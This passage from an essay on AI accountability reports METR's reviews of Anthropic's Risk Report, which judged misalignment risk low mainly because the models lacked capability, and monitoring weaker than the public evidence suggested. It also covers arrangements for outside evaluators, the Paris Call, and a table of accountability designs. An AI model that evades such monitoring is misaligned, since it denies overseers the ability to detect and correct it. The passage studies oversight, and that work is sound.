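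Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

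For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they couldn't look for problems the report left out. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers said they hadn't changed any conclusions.

METR had agreed to those terms before Anthropic announced new ones in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of staff, and that the company can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

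Greater access seems to have made a difference. Anthropic shared extensive internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the review's findings depended on the missing material. Scrutiny can also change what a company says. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's previous report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version.

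Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accounting firm with such ties might have to turn down the audit. The new terms, which came a month after Gyges wrote, address part of the complaint about publication but not the one about authority, because METR can report that a model is dangerous but can't stop Anthropic from using it.

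Other companies can also offer outside assessors less access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

### The Paris Call

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The signatories promised to have models tested by outsiders "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the text set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

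Shared alerts could be useful, because a fault in one company's model may also exist in another's. But the signatories didn't agree on who decides when testing is appropriate, or on a penalty for a company that decides testing is never appropriate. Governments and companies could therefore blame each other if no testing was done. The alerts also might not cover the welfare agency's 1,080 mistakes, which might seem serious only to the people affected.

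### Who could still pass responsibility on?

| Design | Who answers to whom | Main sanction | How someone could still pass responsibility on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Agency leaders to the public or an elected body | No permission to use the program | Leaders say that the elected body approved it |
| Named senior officer | An executive to a regulator | A fine or ban | The organisation blames an officer who had little power |
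| Bias audit, as in New York City | The employer to a city department | Fines of up to $1,500 per violation | The employer says that its tool is exempt, or that the audit was clean |
| Appeal | The agency to a tribunal, case by case | Reversal of the decision | Leaders treat each mistake as a one-off |
| Ombudsman | The agency to the ombudsman | Usually a published recommendation | The agency ignores the report, or cites it as an endorsement |
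| Independent investigation | Everyone involved to the investigator | Publication of the causes | Everyone can accept the findings and dispute who should pay |
| Private inspector | The supplier to the inspector, and the inspector to the government | Loss of a certificate or licence | The supplier and the agency point to the certificate |
| Amodei's plan | The developer to the government | Blocked training or release | The developer says that its model passed, and deployers fall outside the plan |

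Under all of these designs, somebody can still avoid responsibility, and combining them doesn't automatically help. If the welfare agency had an approving council, an outside auditor and a certified supplier, its director could blame any of them. When many people contribute to a decision, it becomes hard to hold any one of them responsible, which the political scientist Dennis Thompson called the "problem of many hands" in 1980.

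Of these proposals, the named officer makes it hardest for someone with real power over the program to avoid responsibility, because buying software or hiring an auditor doesn't end her duty to take reasonable steps. Approval before use would create a written record for her to answer for, and auditors she neither chose nor paid could show whether the program performed as promised. But if she did everything reasonable and the program was still wrong, the households could go unpaid. A law could prevent this by requiring the agency to find and repay everyone it had wrongly accused, whoever was at fault. The agency could then try to recover the $3.2 million from its supplier without making the households wait for the outcome.
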